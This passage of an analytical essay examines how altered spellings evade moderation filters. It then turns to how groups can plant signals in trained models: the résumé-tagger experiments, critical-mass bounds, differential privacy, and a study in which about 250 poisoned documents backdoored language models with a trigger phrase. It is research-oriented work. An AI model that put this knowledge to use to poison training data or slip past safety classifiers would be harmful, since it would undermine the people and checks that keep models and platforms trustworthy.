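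A filter could counter this by removing the dots from its word list and from every post before comparing them. But words that differ only in their dots would then become identical, and the filter would flag harmless ones. There appear to be no removal rates for this case either, and no comparison with dotted versions of the same posts, so a dotless post that stayed up might also have stayed up with its dots.

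There is a little more evidence about the vaccine terms of 2021. Steinberg reports that people respelled "vaccine" by sound, wrote "COVID" with a zero, and gave Facebook groups harmless names such as "Dinner Party". But Facebook still flagged a false post about vaccine mandates in which the writer had misspelled the vaccine's brand name. When Steinberg's outlet, PolitiFact, mentioned the zero spelling to Twitter, the company said it was working to add it to its detection systems.

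One Instagram user announced that they had misspelled a word to test whether Instagram would attach its usual link to vaccine information. Eight days later, the post had no link. This suggests the misspelling worked, but the user didn't post the same text with the correct spelling, so nobody knows whether Instagram would have added the link to that version.

Facebook said at the time that it had removed 20 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation and labelled more than 190 million. These totals don't measure how much it missed, or how much of what it caught was disguised. A company spokesperson also argued that coded language was a sign that enforcement was working, though it may only show that people believed it was.

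### Avoiding filters that may not exist

People on TikTok and similar apps use algospeak because they fear the software will remove their videos or show them to fewer viewers. Algospeak includes altered spellings such as "seggs" for "sex" and code words such as "unalive". Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. The creators mostly tried to predict how the algorithm would treat a video and changed their words in advance. A creator who does this never finds out whether the plain word would have caused trouble.

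TikTok publishes no official list of banned words, according to PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language*, so creators guess and share their guesses. A YouTube spokesperson says in BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that the company has no list of banned or restricted words. Meta and TikTok told the BBC much the same, although TikTok would not speak on the record. All three companies say they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published rules, and that they always tell the user when they do.

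Creators describe losing videos, recommendations and accounts. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, told the BBC that TikTok took down several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day, while the same videos stayed up on Instagram and YouTube. TikTok denied his appeals without showing him which sentence was at fault. Tanaya Narendra, a doctor who teaches sexual health, says in the Hindustan Times' *Seggs, grape, unalive* that Meta told her it would stop recommending her account to people who didn't already follow it. A sex educator named Plumb lost her TikTok account after repeated flags, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*.

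These people were penalised, but they can't know whether a particular word was responsible. The companies' denials and the users' complaints may both be true, because a classifier doesn't need a list of banned words. Any word that often appears in rule-breaking posts can also raise the score of a medical video. A company could truthfully say that it bans no words while its software treats some of them as strong evidence of rule-breaking.

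The companies' record also gives creators reason to doubt their denials. BBC News reports that leaked documents from 2019 showed TikTok telling moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a blunt attempt to prevent bullying and said it had since ended the practice. In 2023 TikTok admitted it had a tool for making chosen videos spread. Meta openly reduced the reach of political posts between 2023 and 2025. None of this shows that a platform hides posts for containing "kill".

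Few people have tested whether platforms suppress particular words. According to Babbel's *How Censorship Is Creating A New TikTok Language*, the Washington Post filled a TikTok video with words that its journalists thought the app was flagging, and the video did very well. This counts against a simple automatic ban, but it was one video from a famous newspaper, and TikTok's software might treat an unknown account differently. The digital-rights group EFF describes a more systematic project, Tracking Exposed, which collected data from volunteers' browsers and ran automated tests to find out what several platforms promoted or buried.

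Researchers could run a better test by posting the same messages from many accounts, choosing at random which posts get the altered spelling, and recording removals, warnings and views. If a platform removed 4% of posts with the plain word and 2% of those with the altered one, they would need more than 1,100 posts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A creator with a few dozen videos can't learn much from their own results.

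View counts are a particularly bad guide to whether a code beats a filter, because a code can also attract views by being fun. During protests in the United States against immigration raids in 2025, thousands of people pretended to be posting about a "music festival" in Los Angeles because they believed platforms were hiding news of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic told his audience that there was no evidence of such suppression. In his account, viewers engaged more with the coded videos because they liked being in on the joke, so the algorithms spread those videos further, and their success convinced people that the plain versions were being held back.

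### Chinese captions and an imagined list

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) has the best measurements of how often people do this. Zhao examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that retell films, from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. He looked for one kind of alteration, in which Latin letters (usually the first letter of the pronunciation) replace part or all of a Chinese word. He used a language model to help compile 2,067 such forms and checked them by hand.

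About 80% of the channels altered words at some point, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Words about killing had the highest rate, and even those appeared in their normal form 94% of the time. A high participation rate among users can therefore go with a very low rate among posts, which is why the recall formula needs the share of posts. (The true rates are higher, because Zhao did not count emoji, code words or words left out of the captions.)

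To see what creators might be worried about, Zhao restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran the captions through two commercial services that warn creators about risky words. The services flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered (35.7%), and they produced thousands of warnings about words that creators had left alone. So the creators were not just following these services. The services are not the platform's own filter, and Zhao notes that they may exaggerate the risk to seem useful, which makes it more striking that they flagged so few of the altered words.

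Some caution does have a legal basis. China prohibits absolute claims such as "best" in advertising, and creators often altered such words even when describing a film. A vice president of Douyin said that the platform restricts wording only for people selling goods, and called the lists of supposedly sensitive words rumours.

The 498 videos with a built-in advertisement are weak evidence that clear rules reduce guesswork. Creators altered words at an overall rate 1.3 percentage points lower in these videos, although Zhao had expected them to alter more because money was at stake. They altered fewer words about weapons, drugs and the police, but more superlatives (3.0% against 2.2%), than in other videos posted on the same channels on the same day. Advertisers may have made creators pay attention to the actual rule, but with so few videos, the pattern could also reflect the habits of a handful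 of channels.

### What readers lose

Changed spellings cause problems for readers whether or not a filter exists. Someone who searches for suicide prevention videos with the ordinary word may miss those that say "unalive", and a platform's help notice may not appear if the software that triggers it looks for the ordinary word. Readers may also not understand the new term. When Pearlman began calling Epstein "the Island Man", he found that much of his audience didn't know whom he meant.

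The loss also depends on age. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, writes that most people he asks who were born in the last century don't know what the word means, unless they have children or study the internet. Moran sees an advantage in this when the message is false, since a cryptic code keeps misinformation from spreading to outsiders, but such a code also keeps a doctor's advice from reaching them.

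Blind readers often use a screen reader, a program that reads the text on a page aloud. It processes code points rather than shapes, so a look-alike letter that a sighted person never notices can make it mispronounce a word, spell it out or skip part of it. It reads digits as numbers and emoji as their names. How much trouble this causes probably varies a lot between programs, and nobody seems to have measured it for altered posts.

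Deaf viewers have the opposite problem in Zhao's videos. The narrators spoke the ordinary words and altered only the captions, so only people who could hear got the full sentence. The disguise may not have helped, because software that transcribes speech would still have picked up the original word.

Altered words may also change how people see the subject. In *Just say what you mean*, a student newspaper column, Figueroa (2025) argues that words like "grape" for "rape" trivialise what happened to victims and make people less sensitive to it. This is an opinion, and it would take an experiment to find out whether readers take the altered word less seriously. Narendra, who uses such words herself, similarly complains that she encourages patients to name the parts of their bodies without shame, but then has to use baby talk for them on Instagram. "Unalive" has also spread to offline conversations,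 where there is no algorithm to avoid, according to Scientific American.

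## When the detector is retrained on altered text

When an operator retrains a filter on recent posts, some of those posts will contain the altered spelling. Their effect on the new version depends on how many harmless posts also contain that spelling and on where the labels come from.

### What correct labels teach

Suppose 1% of posts break the rules, half of those use the same altered spelling, and reviewers label every post correctly. Then 500 of every 100,000 posts break the rules and use that spelling. If no harmless post uses it, the spelling is a certain sign of a violation. A retrained filter could flag a post for the spelling alone, which would make the disguised posts easier to catch than the plain ones.

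If 1% of harmless posts use the spelling too, perhaps as a joke, that adds 990 posts, and only about a third of the posts with the spelling are violations. Let v be the share of all posts that violate the rules, p the participation rate, and h the share of harmless posts that contain the spelling. Then

share of posts with the spelling that violate = vp / (vp + (1 − v)h).

This share is one half when vp = (1 − v)h, which gives a break-even rate of

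h = vp / (1 − v).

Here that is 0.005 / 0.99, or about 0.5%.

| Harmless posts that use the spelling | Number in 100,000 posts | Share of posts with the spelling that violate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 83% |
| 0.505% | 500 | 50% |
| 1% | 990 | 34% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 9% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 1% |

Above the break-even rate, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't flag a post for its spelling alone, but the spelling is still evidence. If 1% of harmless posts use it, a post with the spelling is 34 times as likely to be a violation as the average post. The spelling stops being evidence only when harmless posts use it as often as violating ones do, which in this example is half of all posts.

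This matters because a classifier combines the spelling with the rest of the text. If 1% of harmless posts contain the spelling, it is 50 times as common in violating posts as in harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds of a violation by 50 (assuming it is independent of the other words). If a post's other words suggest a 2% chance of a violation (odds of 1 to 49), the spelling raises that to just over 50% (odds of 50 to 49). The writer could easily be someone who types in two alphabets and made a mistake.

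The break-even rate also rises with participation. If only 1% of violating posts use the spelling, ten harmless posts per 100,000 that also use it are enough to match them. The filter would have little chance to learn the spelling anyway, because a random training set of 10,000 posts would contain about one violating post that uses it. At 50% participation, the same set would contain about 50.

### Labels from the filter's own misses

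Having people label posts is expensive, so an operator might instead use the filter's past decisions, labeling the posts it removed as violations and the posts it left up as harmless. Violations the filter missed would then be labeled harmless in the training data.

The platform in the earlier example gets a million posts a day, and 10,000 of them break its rules. Half of those 10,000 are altered, and the filter catches 40% of the altered ones. Suppose also that 0.1% of harmless posts contain the altered spelling and that the filter leaves all of them up.

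| Source of the labels | Labelled violating | Labelled harmless | Share labelled violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |
| The filter's decisions | 2,000 | 3,990 | 33% |

The result depends on whether the new version can distinguish the 2,000 posts the old one caught from the 3,000 it missed. If the caught posts also contained an undisguised insult, the new version can learn that difference and will catch roughly the same posts as before. If it can't distinguish the two groups, it will give every post with the spelling a score of about 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, it then flags none of them, and recall on altered posts falls from 40% to zero.

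The next round of training is worse, because all 5,990 posts with the altered spelling are now labelled "harmless". The insult in its ordinary spelling is usually labelled a violation, so the classifier can fit the labels by treating the altered spelling as a sign of harmlessness. It might then lower the score of any post that contains the altered spelling, including posts with other insults spelled normally.

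With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would instead flag all 5,990 posts, including the 990 harmless ones, and a version retrained on those decisions would learn that the spelling always means a violation. Retraining a filter on its own decisions therefore reinforces them, whether they were right or wrong.

A small amount of human review doesn't fix this if the operator simply adds the corrected labels to the rest. Correcting 1% of the 3,000 misses raises the share labelled violating from 33% to 34%, and reviewers would have to correct about 1,000 to bring it above half. If reviewers receive only posts with middling scores, they never see the misses with the lowest scores. Training only on posts that people have reviewed, or giving those posts far more weight, works much better. In a random 1% of the posts with the spelling, about 50 of about 60 posts would be labelled violating, which is close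 to the true share.

### Planting a signal on purpose

Nobody in that example was trying to change what the filter learned. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied groups that do try to change what an algorithm learns. They had in mind people such as freelancers, whose work depends on how a platform's software ranks them.

They describe the training data as a mixture:

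P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.

P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data, P* is the distribution of the group's altered data, and α is the share of people who belong to the group. α differs slightly from the participation rate used for moderation, which counts only people who break the rules. If rule-breakers write 1% of all posts and nobody else joins in, α can't exceed 1%, even if they all take part.

The group picks a signal, such as an unusual character, and a target label y*. In the simplest strategy, each member adds the signal to their text and changes its label to y*. The group's success, S(α), is the chance that the trained model gives y* to a random ordinary text after someone adds the signal to it. The critical mass is the smallest α for which S(α) reaches a chosen level.

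The proof uses the same idea as for the break-even rate. Among training texts that contain the signal, all of the group's have the target label, while other people's may have different ones. The best possible classifier picks the more common label for texts with the signal, so the group succeeds if its texts outnumber those of people who use the signal by coincidence.

Hardt and colleagues corrected their result in 2024, after Etienne Gauthier found a mistake in the part about imperfect classifiers. The corrected bound is

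S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × (((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)) × ξ.

- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, or an upper limit for that share.
- Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the target label in ordinary data with the signal. It can't be more than 1.
- ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfectly trained classifier, and at 0.5 the bound guarantees nothing.

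For a perfectly trained classifier, the middle fraction is just Δ. Taking the worst case, Δ = 1, and a signal found in 0.1% of ordinary data, the guarantee becomes 1 − 0.001 × (1 − α)/α:

| Group's share of the data | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 50.1% |
| 0.5% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 99.1% |

A group only as large as the number of people who use the signal by accident is guaranteed almost no success, while a group ten times that size is guaranteed about 90%. Solving for α gives a critical mass of at most 0.99% for 90% success. This upper limit rises to 1.64% if ε is 0.2 instead of 0. These are worst-case guarantees, so a smaller group may also succeed.

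Often people can change their text but not its label. The group's alternative is to have only the members who already have the target label add the signal. The result then also depends on the smallest chance that any ordinary text has of getting the target label. Hardt and colleagues call this chance p, but it is b here because p already stands for the participation rate. For a perfectly trained classifier, the critical mass is at most

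α* ≤ (1 − b)ξ / ((1 − S*)b),

where S* is the level of success that the group wants. With the same signal and 90% success, this gives 1% if b is 0.5, 9% if b is 0.1, and 99% if b is 0.01. When some texts almost never get the target label, the theory guarantees success only to a group that includes nearly everyone.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the strategies on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They used 25,000 to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, and used the rest to test it. They trained the model more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes.

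The planted signal was a small dash that no résumé in the collection used, inserted after every 20 words. To measure success, the researchers added the dash to every test résumé and counted how often the model's tags included the target skill and how often that skill was the model's top choice.

When members could change their labels as well as their text, the group had near-perfect success with under 0.5% of the data, or 125 résumés, according to the paper's results section. The introduction gives a tighter figure of fewer than 100 résumés.

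When members could change only their text, the model reliably included the target skill once about 10% of the people with that skill took part. The introduction describes this as a few hundred résumés, but the number varied a lot with the skill:

| Target skill | Share of résumés with the skill | Altered résumés needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 11% | 275 |
| Web developer | 23% | 575 |
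| Software developer | 50% | 1,250 |

The text-only strategy also didn't reliably make the target skill the top choice. Hardt and colleagues suspected that some résumés had almost no chance of getting the target label in ordinary data, which corresponds to a small b. To check, they gave some training résumés random labels, so that every kind of résumé sometimes had the target label. Even a small share of random labels made the strategy much more successful. This supports their explanation and suggests that a platform with careless labels is easier to influence.

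The groups' two strategies also worked better when the model made more passes through the training data, up to five. The spacing of the dashes made little difference.

The experiment matches the theory on the direction of these effects, but the theory doesn't explain how many résumés were needed. No ordinary résumé contained the dash, so ξ was effectively zero, and the bound then guarantees success for a group of any size unless ε reaches 0.5. But a neural network needs a certain number of examples to learn a new association, and the bound can't be used to predict that number because it assumes the classifier already fits the data to within ε.

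### Why a filter is harder to influence than a résumé tagger

The main difference in moderation is that the operator assigns the labels. Suppose a group adds a rare character to its abusive posts, hoping the filter will learn to treat the character as harmless. Reviewers will still label the posts abusive, so the filter will learn to associate the character with abuse. But if the operator uses the filter's own decisions as labels, every abusive post the filter misses will be labeled harmless without any member changing the label. The group then has some of the power that made the first résumé strategy so effective, at least while its posts keep getting through.

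The group could also add the character to harmless posts, which reviewers would correctly label harmless. This text-only strategy has the problem of a small b, because reviewers almost never label a blatant threat harmless. It also takes many posts. In the first example, where 500 violating posts use a spelling, the group would need 500 harmless posts with that spelling to reach the break-even rate, and 49,500, or 99 for each violating post, to make the spelling useless as evidence. Even then, the filter could still use the other words.

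Normalisation can also remove the signal before the filter learns from it. Hardt and colleagues needed a character that was rare in ordinary text, and such characters are the easiest for an operator to find and replace. A common misspelling in ordinary letters is more likely to survive the cleaning, but more people make it by accident, so ξ is higher and the group needs more members. For normalisation to help, the operator has to clean the training posts and the incoming posts in the same way. If it cleans only the training posts, incoming posts will still contain a character that is missing from the filter's training data, as they did before retraining.

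Members also have to agree on the signal. The Instagram community produced about 40 variants of each restricted hashtag. A hundred altered texts divided evenly among 40 spellings would give the model two or three examples of each, although it might learn something the spellings have in common.

People who mix two alphabets for innocent reasons would instead want the filter to ignore the mixing. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Each member leaves their text unchanged but gives it the label it would most likely have if nobody knew about the mixing. If knowing about the mixing changes the probability of a label by at most 1 percentage point on average, the critical mass for 90% success is at most 17%. This strategy also depends on control over the labels, which users of a social network don't normally have.

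### Mistakes, rivals and people who wait

Hardt and colleagues assumed that every member follows the instructions perfectly. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues repeated the résumé task with members who used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. In some cases, many such mistakes reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to just under 60%.

They also found that a group making up 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group of 0.5% with 40% making mistakes. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly, 0.3% of the data against 0.225%, so the mistakes must have done harm beyond reducing the number of useful participants.

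Their bound shows one way this can happen. It treats the faulty texts as a third part of the mixture and subtracts an extra term from the guarantee, which is large if many faulty texts contain the intended signal but have a different label. For a perfectly trained classifier and the same signal as before, invented groups would get these guarantees:

| Group | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 1% of the data, no mistakes | 90.1% |
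| 0.8%, no mistakes | 87.6% |
| 0.8% without mistakes and 0.2% with, half of these with the signal and a wrong label | 75.1% |

By this measure, the careless fifth of the group would have helped more by staying at home.

The same formula covers two separate groups. If their signals never overlap, the second group doesn't lower the first group's guarantee, and may raise it slightly by taking up some of the data. If they use the same signal for opposite labels, the first group's guarantee falls by the second group's size divided by the first's. A group of 1% opposed by one of 0.2% would be guaranteed 70% instead of 90%, and one opposed by an equally large group would be guaranteed nothing. Reviewers who correctly label some of a group's posts have the same effect as a rival group. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) likewise reports that the results depend on the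 groups' sizes and how closely their aims agree.

A real group would also have to guess most of the quantities in these formulas, since its members can't count how many of the platform's posts contain a given character. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) point out in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that groups need to estimate their effect before they act, because changing their data can be risky for members. They propose ways to make this estimate from data the group can observe, and test them on product ratings.

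People also need a reason to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining costs c, members gain S(α), and people who stay out still gain a fraction γ of that. Joining makes sense only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ).

With a cost of 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the group must have a success rate above 40% before it attracts anyone who thinks this way. With γ = 0.9, the rate would have to be above 200%, so nobody would join. An altered spelling is probably closer to the second case, because anyone can copy it once it works, while the first people to use it risk losing posts or accounts. People may still spread a spelling because it is fun or shows that they belong to a group.

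### Private training

Some companies train models with differential privacy, which limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one person's data. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) shows that differential privacy also makes it harder for a group to plant a signal.

In ordinary training, each example changes the model's settings, and an unusual example can change them a lot. Private training first scales down any example's change that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the total. Both steps weaken a signal that only a few examples contain.

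Solanki and colleagues used the résumés, two image collections and a bank marketing dataset. Members could change both their data and their labels. Stronger privacy raised the critical mass on all four but also made the models less accurate. They conclude that a firm can't rely on privacy to keep groups from influencing its model unless it accepts a model too inaccurate to compete. They found no evidence that any firm has used privacy for this purpose.

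The formal privacy guarantee offers little protection against a group. At a privacy budget of 1, the strictest setting Solanki and colleagues tested, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7 (apart from a tiny allowance for failure). For ten people acting together, the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The resistance the researchers measured probably comes from the shortened pulls and the noise, which make any rare pattern hard to learn.

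That is also a disadvantage for an abuse filter. A new altered spelling is a rare pattern too, so the private training that protects the filter from learning wrong patterns would presumably also make it harder for the filter to learn the spelling from correctly labelled posts.

Members of a group may also want some privacy. Solanki and colleagues note that weaker privacy makes the group's signal more effective but its members easier to identify. In their simple model of this tradeoff, a group can therefore be better off with moderate privacy than with none.

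### A fixed number of documents

Hardt and colleagues give the size of a group as a share of the data, which suggests that a larger platform needs a larger group. A 2025 result about language models seems to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

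The two results are compatible if the signal is rare enough. If 0.1% of ordinary texts contain the signal, a platform with ten times as much data has ten times as many accidental users of it, so the group has to grow in proportion. If no ordinary text contains it, the group only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn from. Hardt and colleagues mention earlier theoretical work on backdoors that also concluded that a fixed number of examples can be enough if the model has enough capacity to memorise them. Their own experiment used only one size of training set, so it can't show whether 100 résumés would also be enough among 25 million.

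A person who posts on a social network supplies only the text an abuse filter is trained on, not its label, so 250 altered posts may not be enough to control the filter. A language model learns to predict the next words, so whoever writes a training document controls both the signal and the response to it. Members also controlled both in the résumé strategy, where they changed their own labels.

Some people on internet forums have written þ (thorn, a letter used in Old English and still used in Icelandic) instead of "th", hoping that AI companies will train language models on their comments and end up with worse models. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has any effect.

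Comments written with þ in place of "th" would probably have very little effect on a model trained on them. If 100 people each wrote 20 comments of 50 words a day for a year, they would produce 36.5 million words, or about four in every million of a ten-trillion-word training set. The 250 documents show that a tiny share can still have an effect, but they consistently linked a trigger to a particular response, whereas these comments only use þ where ordinary English has "th". A model that learned from them would get better at reading þ and might write it when a prompt already contained it, but neither change would do much damage.

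A company could also replace þ with "th" in English text before training, as long as it left Icelandic alone. Researchers could test whether the letter does any harm without that step by training two small models on the same text, except with a known share of the comments altered for one of them, and comparing how well both predict ordinary English.
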